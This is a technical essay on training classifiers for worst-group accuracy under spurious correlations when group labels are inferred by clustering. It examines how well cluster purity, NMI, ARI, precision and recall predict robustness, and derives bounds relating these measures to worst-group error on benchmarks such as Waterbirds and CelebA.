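# Cluster purity and the worst-group accuracy gained from inferred group labels

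## Training for the worst group when the groups are unknown

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data although the feature does not determine the label. A classifier that relies on such a feature scores well until it is tested on data where the link no longer holds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals rather than on the disease.

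A standard remedy is to group the training examples by whether they follow the link or break it, then train the classifier to improve on the group where it does worst. This requires group labels. When there are none, researchers can guess the groups by clustering the training examples and treating each cluster as a group. The clusters rarely match the true groups exactly, and it is not obvious how much the mismatch reduces the gain in worst-group accuracy.

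### Groups, and the worst of them

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, now a standard benchmark for this problem. Its images show birds cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto water (ocean, lake) or land (forest) backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. The background is therefore a spurious attribute, which predicts the label almost perfectly in training but has no bearing on what the bird is.

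A group is all the examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) give the group sizes in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, but they swap the two bird labels and the two background labels, so the arrangement below follows Sagawa and colleagues' description of the data.

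| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups: they break the usual link, and together they make up 240 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big],$$

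where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$. A classifier that looked at the background and nothing else would be right on 95% of the training images and have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real networks are less extreme, but they err in the same direction. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

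$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

In the 2019 experiments, an ERM-trained ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying two in five of them lowers the average by less than half a point.

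The network classified every training image in all four groups correctly, and the gap appeared only on new images. Idrissi and colleagues reproduce the effect in a toy problem with one spurious feature, one feature that determines the class, and 1,200 noise features. ERM uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and memorises the few exceptions by their noise, which doesn't help it classify a new exception, such as a waterbird in a forest.

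CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same problem in unedited photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men, about 6% of the blond class. The same kind of network, trained by ERM, had 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group imbalance also differs more between the classes than in Waterbirds, because the non-blond class is nearly half men and half women. A clustering method therefore needs to find a small minority group only in the blond class.

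### Training for the worst group when the labels exist

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average in the ERM objective with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

with $g_i$ the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ the size of group $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weight of a group in proportion to the exponential of its current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and scales the update of the network by the weight of the group in hand. The network never receives the group label as an input, so it needs none at test time.

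Group DRO minimizes the maximum group loss, but a network that fits all its training examples has almost no loss on any group, so there is little left to minimize. With default settings, group DRO and ERM both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights stopped it from fitting every example, and group DRO then reached 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ERM.

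Two simpler methods use the same labels. Group-balanced sampling makes every group appear equally often in training, by discarding examples from large groups or drawing more often from small ones. Upweighting multiplies the loss of each minority example by a fixed factor, typically the inverse of its group's frequency. Neither is clearly worse than group DRO on images. Idrissi and colleagues measured 89.1% on Waterbirds after cutting all groups to the size of the smallest, and 87.1% with group DRO. Joshi, Xue and colleagues compared group balancing with group DRO on five image datasets in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), a benchmark they later revised. They found group balancing ahead on all except CelebA.

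Group labels also play a role in choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 points for ERM. Baselines also depend on how thoroughly they are tuned. After a wide search, the ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues scored 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, while the best ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues scored 63.7%. A gain over ERM therefore means little unless both figures come from the same experiment.

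### The two-stage procedure

Labelling the spurious attribute of every training example is expensive and requires knowing what the attribute is. GEORGE, a method from 2020, doesn't need these labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) describes it in two stages.

GEORGE first infers the groups. It trains an ordinary ERM model on the class labels and records the activations of the model's next-to-last layer as a feature vector for each training example. It then compresses these vectors to fewer dimensions and clusters them separately within each class, because a group combines a class label, which is known, with an attribute value, which is not. In the second stage, it trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters in place of the true groups. It also uses accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation set to decide which version of the model to keep,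 so it needs no group labels.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that the features of a biased model must reveal the groups, at least to a degree. The final layer of the network computes its prediction from the features alone, so if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A large accuracy gap therefore implies that the features of the two groups differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the groups are to separate. Consistent with this, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) shows the test images of CelebA grouped by the spurious attribute in the feature space of an ERM model. However, Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods such as k-means often missed small clusters even when these were well separated, and small clusters are often the ones that matter. They had to split the data more finely than the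 usual criterion suggests and then filter out the fragments that looked accidental.

Later methods vary both stages. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) cluster features from a pretrained encoder, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters itself. They then train an image generator to produce new examples for the rare clusters, train a model with ordinary ERM on the enlarged dataset, and retrain its last layer on synthetic images balanced across clusters. They treat the clusters as proxies and do not claim that these are the true groups.

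Other methods infer groups from a model's errors. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a final model on data in which those examples appear many times over. The idea is that a model stopped early has learned the spurious attribute and little else, so that its mistakes are mostly minority examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how strong the effect should be. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples whose attribute agrees with their class, and suppose the early model predicts the attribute, whatever the class, except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. It is then wrong on $1-\epsilon$ of the minority and on $\epsilon$ of the majority, and by Bayes' rule

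$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon=0.02$, the minority share rises from 5% of the training data to 72% of the mistakes. This result is sensitive to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.10$ the same formula gives only 32% (my calculation, not a figure from the paper), because the majority is so large that even a low error rate adds many majority examples to the set of mistakes.

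### The other datasets

Waterbirds and CelebA carry most of the evidence. The remaining experiments use these:

- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; negation words such as "never" go with contradiction.
- CivilComments: online comments, toxic or not, with mentions of a gender, religion or other identity as the attribute.
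- U-MNIST: handwritten digits, below five against five and above, after the removal of 95% of the eights. Its groups are the ten digits, so it has a rare subclass but no spurious attribute in the strict sense.
- ISIC: photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant; about half the benign ones show a brightly coloured patch.
- Colored MNIST: handwritten digits whose colour goes with the class in training.
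- MetaShift: photographs of cats and dogs, in surroundings that go with one animal or the other.
- UrbanCars: two kinds of car and two spurious attributes at once, the background and an accompanying object, which makes eight groups.
- SpuCoAnimals: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each class mostly on its own kind of background.
- SpuCoSun: four kinds of place, each with its own kind of computer-generated object, in sixteen groups; it comes in one version where networks learn the object early in training and one where they learn it later.

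### A guarantee or a ceiling

Sagawa and colleagues found a hint in 2019 that robust training tolerates inaccurate groups. They repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label, instead giving group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM, so training with these substitute attributes achieved about 84% of the gain. However, lipstick is a good proxy for gender in celebrity portraits, and a cluster may be a much worse proxy for the true attribute.

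How much robustness is left if the clusters only partly match the true groups? The usual measure of the match is purity, the share of examples that belong to the most common true group in their cluster. People who expect purity to determine this may be making either of two claims.

One claim is that clusters of a given purity guarantee at least a certain worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues prove a similar result under strong assumptions, namely that each subclass forms its own Gaussian cloud in a feature space the method can access. Such a guarantee fails if a model trained with pure clusters can still do badly on a true group.

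The other claim is that cluster purity sets a ceiling on worst-group accuracy, which can be raised only by inferring the groups better. The title of *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) makes nearly the same claim. Evidence that impure clusters can lead to accuracy close to what the true group labels give would refute it. GEORGE improved on ERM with clusters that were far from pure, which counts against a very low ceiling but not against one somewhat below the accuracy reached with true labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), a short report on a method that flags suspected minority examples, provides stronger evidence against a ceiling. Its detector flagged roughly twice as many examples as the minority groups contain, so at least about half the flags were wrong, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds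 from 57.3% to 80.8%. That result comes from one dataset and one random seed, and 80.8% is still well short of the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with true labels and a tuned group DRO.

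## What cluster purity measures and what it misses

To measure purity, a researcher needs the group labels that the clustering method went without. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering*, part of a 2008 textbook, treats purity as the accuracy of a simple guess. Give every example the label that is commonest in its cluster, and purity is the share of examples for which the guess is right. For clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$, true groups $g$ and $N$ examples,

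$$\text{purity}(C_k)=\max_g\frac{|C_k\cap g|}{|C_k|},\qquad \text{purity}=\sum_k\frac{|C_k|}{N}\,\text{purity}(C_k)=\frac1N\sum_k\max_g|C_k\cap g|.$$

Overall purity is an average weighted by cluster size, so a cluster of 700 examples counts 70 times as much as a cluster of 10.

### Purity, precision, recall and lift

Suppose a method divides 1,000 landbirds into three clusters. The counts are invented, but the split of 950 on land and 50 on water roughly matches the proportions in the Waterbirds training set.

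| Cluster | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 2 | 702 |
| B | 230 | 13 | 243 |
| C | 20 | 35 | 55 |

Cluster A is 99.7% pure, B 94.7% and C 63.6%. Overall purity is (700 + 230 + 35) / 1,000, or 96.5%.

The other measures describe how well a cluster captures one group, here the landbirds on water. Precision is the share of a cluster's examples that belong to the group. It is 64% for C (35 of 55) and 5% for B (13 of 243). Recall is the share of the group's examples that fall in the cluster, which is 70% for C (35 of 50). Both are needed because a cluster of just one landbird on water has 100% precision but 2% recall, while a cluster containing the whole class has 100% recall but 5% precision.

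Lift is precision divided by the group's share of its class. C has a lift of 12.7, so a bird drawn from C is 12.7 times as likely to be on water as a landbird drawn at random. B is much purer than C, but its lift is only 1.07. It contains birds on water at about the same rate as its class, so it does almost nothing to separate them.

### Purity for the class, the attribute or the group

Purity also depends on which labels the clusters are compared with. Suppose one method sorts the Waterbirds training images perfectly by background, and another sorts them perfectly by bird type. The background clusters have a purity of 100% for the spurious attribute and 95.0% for the class, and the bird clusters have the reverse. Both have a purity of 95.0% for the four groups, but the background clusters are more useful. A researcher can combine them with the class labels, which are already available, to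 recover the true groups exactly, while the bird clusters only repeat the class labels.

*Out of Spuriousity* reports purity separately for the class (hair colour) and the attribute (gender), because its method, PRUSC, clusters all of CelebA at once. With eight clusters, purity was 97.0% for hair colour and 97.3% for gender. Purity for the group must then lie between 94.3% and 97.0%, because it cannot exceed either figure and at most 5.7% of the images can differ from their cluster's most common hair colour or gender. Even at 97.0%, every blond man could be in a cluster dominated by another group, because blond men are less than 1% of the training set.

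When at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, PRUSC treats the cluster's examples from other classes as likely minority examples and includes them in its retraining data. High class purity is not a goal of the method, because if every cluster contained only one class, there would be no such examples to find.

SAGE, like GEORGE, clusters within each class, so class purity is always 100% and attribute purity equals group purity.

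### The majority baseline

In a class where 95% of the examples belong to one group, purity cannot fall below 0.95, although the textbook gives its lower bound as 0. Putting the whole class in a single cluster gives a purity of 0.95 without separating the groups.

A short derivation, which comes from no paper, shows what it takes to rise above that level. Let cluster $k$ hold $M_k$ majority and $m_k$ minority examples of a class with two groups, and let $M$ be the size of the majority. The larger of $M_k$ and $m_k$ equals $M_k+\max(0,\,m_k-M_k)$. Adding this up over the clusters gives

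$$\text{purity}=\frac{M}{N}+\frac1N\sum_k\max(0,\;m_k-M_k).$$

The term $M/N$ is the majority baseline. A cluster raises purity above this baseline only if it contains more minority than majority examples, and only the surplus counts. For a group that makes up 5% of its class, that requires a lift above 10.

Clusters can therefore be informative without raising purity. Suppose one cluster contains 905 landbirds on land and 5 on water, and another contains 45 of each. The second cluster contains 90% of the minority group and is half minority, compared with 5% for the class as a whole. Purity is still 95.0%, the same as if the whole class were one cluster.

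Purity can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the groups. Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, because the most common groups in the two pieces together contain at least as many examples as the most common group in the original cluster. When every example has its own cluster, purity is 1. Random splitting raises purity only slightly in a very unbalanced class. If the 1,000 landbirds are paired at random, expected purity is only about 95.25%. In a class divided evenly between two groups, random pairs have a purity of about 75%, compared with 50% for a single cluster.

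Near-identical photographs usually share a background along with everything else. A method that divides a dataset into many small clusters of similar images can therefore have high purity even if the background played no special part in forming the clusters.

### What SAGE's purity figures are worth

Luo and colleagues published a purity analysis of SAGE in an appendix to their 2026 paper. The table compares their figures with the purity of the class labels alone, calculated here from the paper's group counts.

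| Dataset | Clusters | Images per cluster, on average | Purity of class labels alone | Purity of SAGE's clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 33 | 86.0% | 93.66% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 168 | 58.0% | 98.17% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 10 | 63.2% | 72.49% |

The Waterbirds baseline is 86.0% rather than 95.0% because Luo and colleagues clustered the training and validation images together for this analysis. The validation set has almost equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, so adding it to the training set raises the number of minority images from 240 to 839. Clusters formed within each class on the training images alone could not score below 95.0%, so a figure of 93.66% would be impossible.

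On the combined data, a purity of 93.66% is 7.7 points above the baseline, a little over half of the possible improvement. The surplus in the formula above is 459 images, so at least 459 of the 839 minority images (55%) must lie in clusters where they outnumber the majority. The true share could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, and it could differ greatly between the two minority groups. About 380 images are not in the most common group in their cluster, and the combined data contains only 189 waterbirds on land. The same purity would therefore be possible even if no cluster had a majority of waterbirds on land.

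Luo and colleagues show two clusters, of 25 training images each, that appear to contain birds on the unusual background, but they report no precision or recall for either. These clusters come from a separate run on the training set, which is the run SAGE uses. The purity analysis does not cover that run. Minority images are much rarer in the training set, which probably makes them harder to isolate.

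CelebA has the highest purity and the largest improvement over the baseline, mostly because of the non-blond class. That class contains 80,164 women and 75,150 men in the combined data, so separating them raises purity a lot. The group that matters for worst-group accuracy is the 1,569 blond men, who make up 0.9% of the images. If every blond man were in a cluster dominated by blond women and every other image were placed perfectly, purity would be 99.1%, higher than SAGE's 98.17%. A purity of 98.17% is therefore possible whether SAGE found nearly all of the blond men or none of them.

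On MetaShift, purity has little to do with minority groups. In the training images, cats appear only on beds or sofas and dogs only with benches or bikes, so no image breaks the link between animal and background. Purity within a class measures whether the clusters separate beds from sofas and benches from bikes.

All 81 validation images show a shelf, which is not among the four backgrounds in the paper's definition of purity. If Luo and colleagues applied the definition as written, even perfect clusters would have scored only 92.7%. They suggest that purity is lower on MetaShift because there are four backgrounds instead of two and because cats and dogs look very different from each other. But each animal was clustered separately, so differences between cats and dogs should not lower purity, although differences among cats, or among dogs, could.

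### Correcting for chance and for the number of clusters

Two common alternatives to purity are normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Mutual information $I(C;G)$ measures how much knowing an example's cluster reduces uncertainty about its group. NMI divides it by the average entropy $H$ of the clusters and the groups:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(C;G)}{\tfrac12\,[H(C)+H(G)]}.$$

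Entropy tends to grow with the number of clusters, so the denominator penalises needless splitting. ARI compares pairs of examples instead. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a group, $P$ the number that share a group, $Q$ the number that share a cluster, and $R$ the number of all pairs. If the clusters were random with the same sizes, $S$ would be $PQ/R$ on average, and

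$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-PQ/R}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/R}.$$

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. The score depends on the assumed model of a random clustering and can be negative, as *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) points out.

The next table applies these measures to six ways of clustering the same 1,000 landbirds. Each pair of numbers gives the number of birds on land and on water in one cluster. Precision and recall refer to the cluster with the highest share of birds on water. The examples and scores were calculated for this comparison and do not come from any paper.

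| Clusters (land + water) | Purity | NMI | ARI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950+50 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 475+25, 475+25 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 905+5, 45+45 | 95.0% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 50% | 90% |
| 700+2, 230+13, 20+35 | 96.5% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 64% | 70% |
| 950+25, 0+25 | 97.5% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 100% | 50% |
| 475+0, 475+0, 0+50 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 100% | 100% |

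Unlike purity, ARI and NMI give no credit for a single cluster or for a split unrelated to the background. But they can be higher for a clustering that misses much of the minority group. A clustering that isolates all 50 birds on water and divides the majority in two has an ARI of 0.16, while one that keeps the majority together but puts half of the birds on water in the same cluster has an ARI of 0.64. NMI ranks them in the same order, by a smaller margin. The first clustering seems better for robust training because it finds the whole minority group.

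Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, explain why large groups dominate ARI. The index is a weighted average of scores for individual clusters and groups. Each weight is the number of pairs inside the cluster or group, which grows roughly with the square of its size. Among the landbirds, the 950 on land form 450,775 pairs and the 50 on water form 1,225, or 0.3% of the total.

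In one of their examples, the clustering recovers four groups of 200 perfectly but completely mixes up sixteen groups of 16, and ARI is still 0.97. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) finds the same effect in simulations with one cluster of 800 and two of 100, where changes to the large cluster dominate the index.

The problem is worse when a researcher computes these measures for all classes together. On the Waterbirds training set, using the class labels as the clusters gives an NMI of 0.85 and an ARI of 0.87 against the four true groups, even though these clusters don't separate either minority group from its majority. Even a score of 0.9 could mean very little, so the measures should be computed within each class.

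Another weakness of NMI is that random clusters do not score zero. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the value expected by chance. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend it when the true groups are unbalanced and some are small, and recommend ARI when the groups are large and of equal size. Adjusted mutual information is therefore the better choice here, especially for methods that produce hundreds of clusters. It does not change the ranking of the six examples, however, because the chance correction is tiny with so few clusters.

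*How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) recommends the pair-set index when large clusters should not dominate the score. This index matches each group to at most one cluster and weights every match equally. That helps small groups, but the index is a poor fit for a method like SAGE. With 180 clusters and four groups, most clusters are unmatched, so the score will be low even if every cluster is pure.

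### What to report for each minority group

No single score for the whole clustering reveals whether a 5% group has been found. Sohoni and colleagues already reported precision and recall for GEORGE's clusters, and other papers could do the same for every minority group. When a method produces many clusters, looking only at the best one understates its success, because the group may be spread over several good clusters. A better approach is to combine all the clusters in which the group's lift exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, such as 2, and report:

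- the number of examples in the group and its share of the class, counted on the data the method actually clustered;
- the combined recall and precision of the selected clusters, with the resulting lift;
- the number of selected clusters and their sizes;
- the same figures after shuffling the group labels within each class.

The shuffled figures matter because small clusters can have a high lift by chance. Clusters in SAGE's Waterbirds analysis contain 33 images on average. If a class with a 5% minority were split at random into clusters of that size, about a fifth of the minority would fall in clusters with a lift of at least 2. A recall of 20% would then be no evidence that the method had found anything.

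For the three invented clusters of landbirds, the threshold selects only C, with a recall of 70%, a precision of 64% and a lift of 12.7. If one cluster holds the whole class, the threshold selects nothing and recall is zero. Waterbirds needs one set of figures for landbirds on water and another for waterbirds on land, while CelebA needs one for blond men. Readers can calculate all of these measures, including with a different threshold, if authors also publish the number of examples from each group in each cluster.

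## What agreement with the true groups guarantees

Group DRO trained on clusters controls the loss on the worst cluster. A guarantee must extend that control to the true groups, and how far it extends depends on precision and recall rather than purity. Two short derivations show this dependence exactly and, apart from a standard first step, are not taken from any paper.

### When every group has its own cluster

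Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $Q_k$ the distribution in cluster $k$. Assume the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. The risk is the average loss, written $R_g(\theta)$ for group $g$ and $\tilde R_k(\theta)$ for cluster $k$. With the simplest such loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

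$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so the error rates on a group and a cluster cannot differ by more than this distance. The same holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

$$|R_g(\theta)-\tilde R_k(\theta)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P_g,Q_k).$$

Precision and recall limit the distance. Suppose a group has 50 examples, its cluster has 39, and they share 35. A random draw from the group picks any given shared example with probability 1/50, and a random draw from the cluster picks it with probability 1/39. The two distributions agree up to the smaller of these, so over all the shared examples they agree on 35/50, or 0.7, and the distance between them is 0.3. In general the agreement is the overlap divided by the larger of the two sizes, which is the smaller of precision and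 recall:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_g,Q_k)\le 1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall}).$$

This is an equality for a fixed list of distinct examples, but only an upper limit for the distributions the examples come from, because a misplaced example may look just like the ones that belong.

Now assume that the groups and clusters pair off one to one, with none left over, and let $\gamma$ be the largest distance in any pair. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the lowest worst-cluster risk and $\theta^*$ the model with the lowest worst-group risk. Then

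$$\max_g R_g(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\max_k \tilde R_k(\hat\theta)+\gamma\;\le\;\max_k \tilde R_k(\theta^*)+\gamma\;\le\;\max_g R_g(\theta^*)+2\gamma.$$

The left-hand inequality replaces groups with clusters, so it needs a cluster for every group. The middle one holds because no model does better on the clusters than $\hat\theta$. The right-hand one replaces clusters with groups, so it needs a group for every cluster, and extra clusters break it. For example, if a method splits off the blurriest landbirds, nothing limits the error of $\theta^*$ on that cluster, and training may lower accuracy on a true group to reduce that error.

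A better proof could not remove the factor of 2. In the following invented example, two groups of 100 have swapped 10 members each, so every precision and recall is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

| Part of the data | Examples | Mistakes by model 1 | Mistakes by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in cluster A | 90 | 29 | 20 |
| Group A, in cluster B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Group B, in cluster A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
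| Group B, in cluster B | 90 | 19 | 10 |

Model 1 makes 29 mistakes in each cluster. Model 2 makes 30 in cluster A and 10 in cluster B, so training for the worst cluster selects model 1. But model 1 is wrong on 39% of group A, while model 2 is wrong on only 20% of each group. Selecting model 1 therefore lowers worst-group accuracy by 19 points, just under the bound of 20.

This guarantee is weak unless the clusters are nearly perfect. Guaranteeing a worst-group accuracy within 5 points of the best possible requires precision and recall of at least 97.5% for every group. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 70%, the bound allows a loss of 60 points.

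It also assumes that training finds $\hat\theta$ and that all the risks refer to new data. A network that fits every training example has zero error on every training cluster and group, so the inequality holds trivially there and gives no information about new data. The relevant precision and recall are those of the clustering rule on new data. A finite training set also adds sampling error, which is worst for the smallest group. Finally, the cross-entropy loss that classifiers usually minimise has no upper limit. If it is capped at $M$, the distance has to be multiplied by $M$.

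### Following one group through many clusters

SAGE produced 180 clusters for the four groups of Waterbirds, so its clusters cannot be matched one-to-one with the groups. A different bound takes into account every cluster that contains examples from a given group. It assumes only that each example belongs to exactly one cluster and that all the rates are computed on the same data.

Let $e_{gk}$ be the error rate on the members of group $g$ that fall in cluster $k$. The group's overall error is the average of these rates, weighted by how the group divides among the clusters:

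$$e_g=\sum_k P(k\mid g)\,e_{gk}.$$

The cluster's error $e_k$ includes the mistakes on group $g$ along with any others, so $e_k\ge P(g\mid k)\,e_{gk}$. Dividing by $P(g\mid k)$, which is the cluster's precision for the group, and remembering that no error rate exceeds 1, gives

$$e_g\;\le\;\sum_k P(k\mid g)\,\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{e_k}{P(g\mid k)}\right).$$

This bound is the best possible without more information, because the two sides are equal when the mistakes in each cluster fall on members of group $g$ first and on other examples only after every member of $g$ in that cluster has been misclassified.

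In a hypothetical set of 1,000 landbirds, 50 are on water and the rest are on land. One cluster contains 35 of the birds on water and 4 of the birds on land, so it identifies landbirds on water with a precision of about 0.9 and a recall of 0.7. The other cluster contains the remaining 15 birds on water and 946 on land. Suppose the model misclassifies 10% of the birds in each cluster.

In the small cluster, at most 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of the birds on water can be wrong, which adds 0.7 × 0.11, or 7.8 points, to the bound. The 15 missing birds are 1.6% of the large cluster. An error rate of 10% there allows 96 mistakes, so all 15 could be wrong, which adds another 30 points. At a purity of 98.1%, the bound is therefore 37.8%, and about four fifths of it comes from the missing birds.

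The next table repeats the calculation for other clusters. The error rate is 10% in every cluster, and the missing birds always make up less than a tenth of the cluster they are in.

| Precision | Recall | From the birds found | From the birds missed | Highest possible error on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 30.0 | 37.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 24.0% |
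| 0.7 | 0.9 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 22.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0% |

Removing every bird that belongs to another group from the small cluster improves the guarantee by less than a percentage point. A cluster with 50% purity that contains 95% of the group gives a much stronger guarantee than one with 90% purity that contains 70%. But the guarantee disappears once purity falls to the cluster's error rate. This happens when the whole class is one cluster, since a model with a 5% error rate could then be misclassifying every bird on water.

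A low error rate in the large cluster would also help, but only if it were below 1.6%. At 0.5%, the missing birds would contribute 9.6 points instead of 30.

Adding the total variation distance to the same cluster error never gives a tighter bound than this one, and would give 40% in the original example. The distance has the advantage of allowing a comparison with the best possible model.

Both bounds assume the worst about the missing birds. If the model is as accurate on them as on the birds in the small cluster, the group's error is at most 11.1% instead of 37.8%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the missing examples resemble the ones the clustering found, which precision and recall don't measure. They may differ, because a waterside photograph with trees behind the bird is more likely than one showing open sea to be grouped with the land backgrounds, and the model may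 also be more likely to misclassify it.

### Published bounds for noisy group labels

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied the same problem for classifiers that must satisfy a fairness constraint, such as similar true positive rates, in groups defined by race or education when the group labels contain errors. They prove that if a model satisfies the constraint on the noisy version of a group, it violates the constraint on the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two. The theorem requires that the quantity in the constraint vary by no more than 1 between examples. An upper limit on the error rate meets this condition, so the theorem covers the first step of the derivation above.

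Few people know the distance itself, so Wang and colleagues bound it by something easier to estimate. Let $G$ be the true group and $\hat G$ the noisy one. If $P(G=j)=P(\hat G=j)$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_j,\hat p_j)\le P(\hat G\neq G\mid G=j),$$

where $p_j$ and $\hat p_j$ are the distributions of the true and the noisy group. The right-hand side is 1 minus recall. Precision does not appear because the assumption takes care of it: when a group and its noisy version have the same size, precision and recall are equal.

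Clusters rarely meet that assumption. If one cluster contains the whole class, no minority member is missing, so the right-hand side is zero, but the true distance can be as large as 0.95. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the lemma to cases where the numbers of true and noisy groups differ, but the sizes would still have to match. That is impossible with more clusters than groups, because clusters that matched every group in size would already account for all the data, leaving none for the extra clusters.

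Even random errors change the group sizes. In the 2020 experiments, Wang and colleagues moved between 10% and 50% of the examples to another group at random, which shrinks large groups and enlarges small ones. Suppose there are three groups, one of them makes up 10% of the data, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The noisy version of that group has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 67%, so the distance could be up to 0.33 rather than the 0.10 that the lemma would give. The distance may well be smaller in practice, since examples moved at random need not differ much from the group they join.

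Wang and colleagues' remedy is to impose the constraint on every distribution within the assumed distance of the noisy group. If that distance is large enough, these distributions include the true group's. An alternative uses the probability of each true group given each noisy label, estimated from a small dataset that has both labels, and it works even when the numbers of true and noisy groups differ. On census and credit data, both methods satisfied the constraints on average at every noise level, whereas training on the noisy groups alone violated them increasingly as the noise rose. However, both methods had higher error rates, especially the one based on distance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the looseness of their lemma.

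Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, bound the worst-group risk directly. Their method learns to predict groups from a small sample with group labels, predicts the groups of all the other training examples and runs group DRO on the result. If the predictor's error rate is at most $r$ on every group, the rarest group has a share $q$ of the population and there are $n$ training examples, then with high probability

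$$\text{worst-group risk}\;\le\;\text{best possible}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac rq+\frac1{\sqrt{qn}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem requires a bounded loss that does not jump as the prediction changes, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the data.

The term $r/q$ reflects low precision, which a small error rate can cause when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose a predictor mislabels 1% of each group among the 1,000 landbirds. On average, it correctly labels 49.5 of the 50 birds on water, but it also puts 9.5 of the 950 birds on land in the water group. Recall for the water group is 99%, but precision is only 84%.

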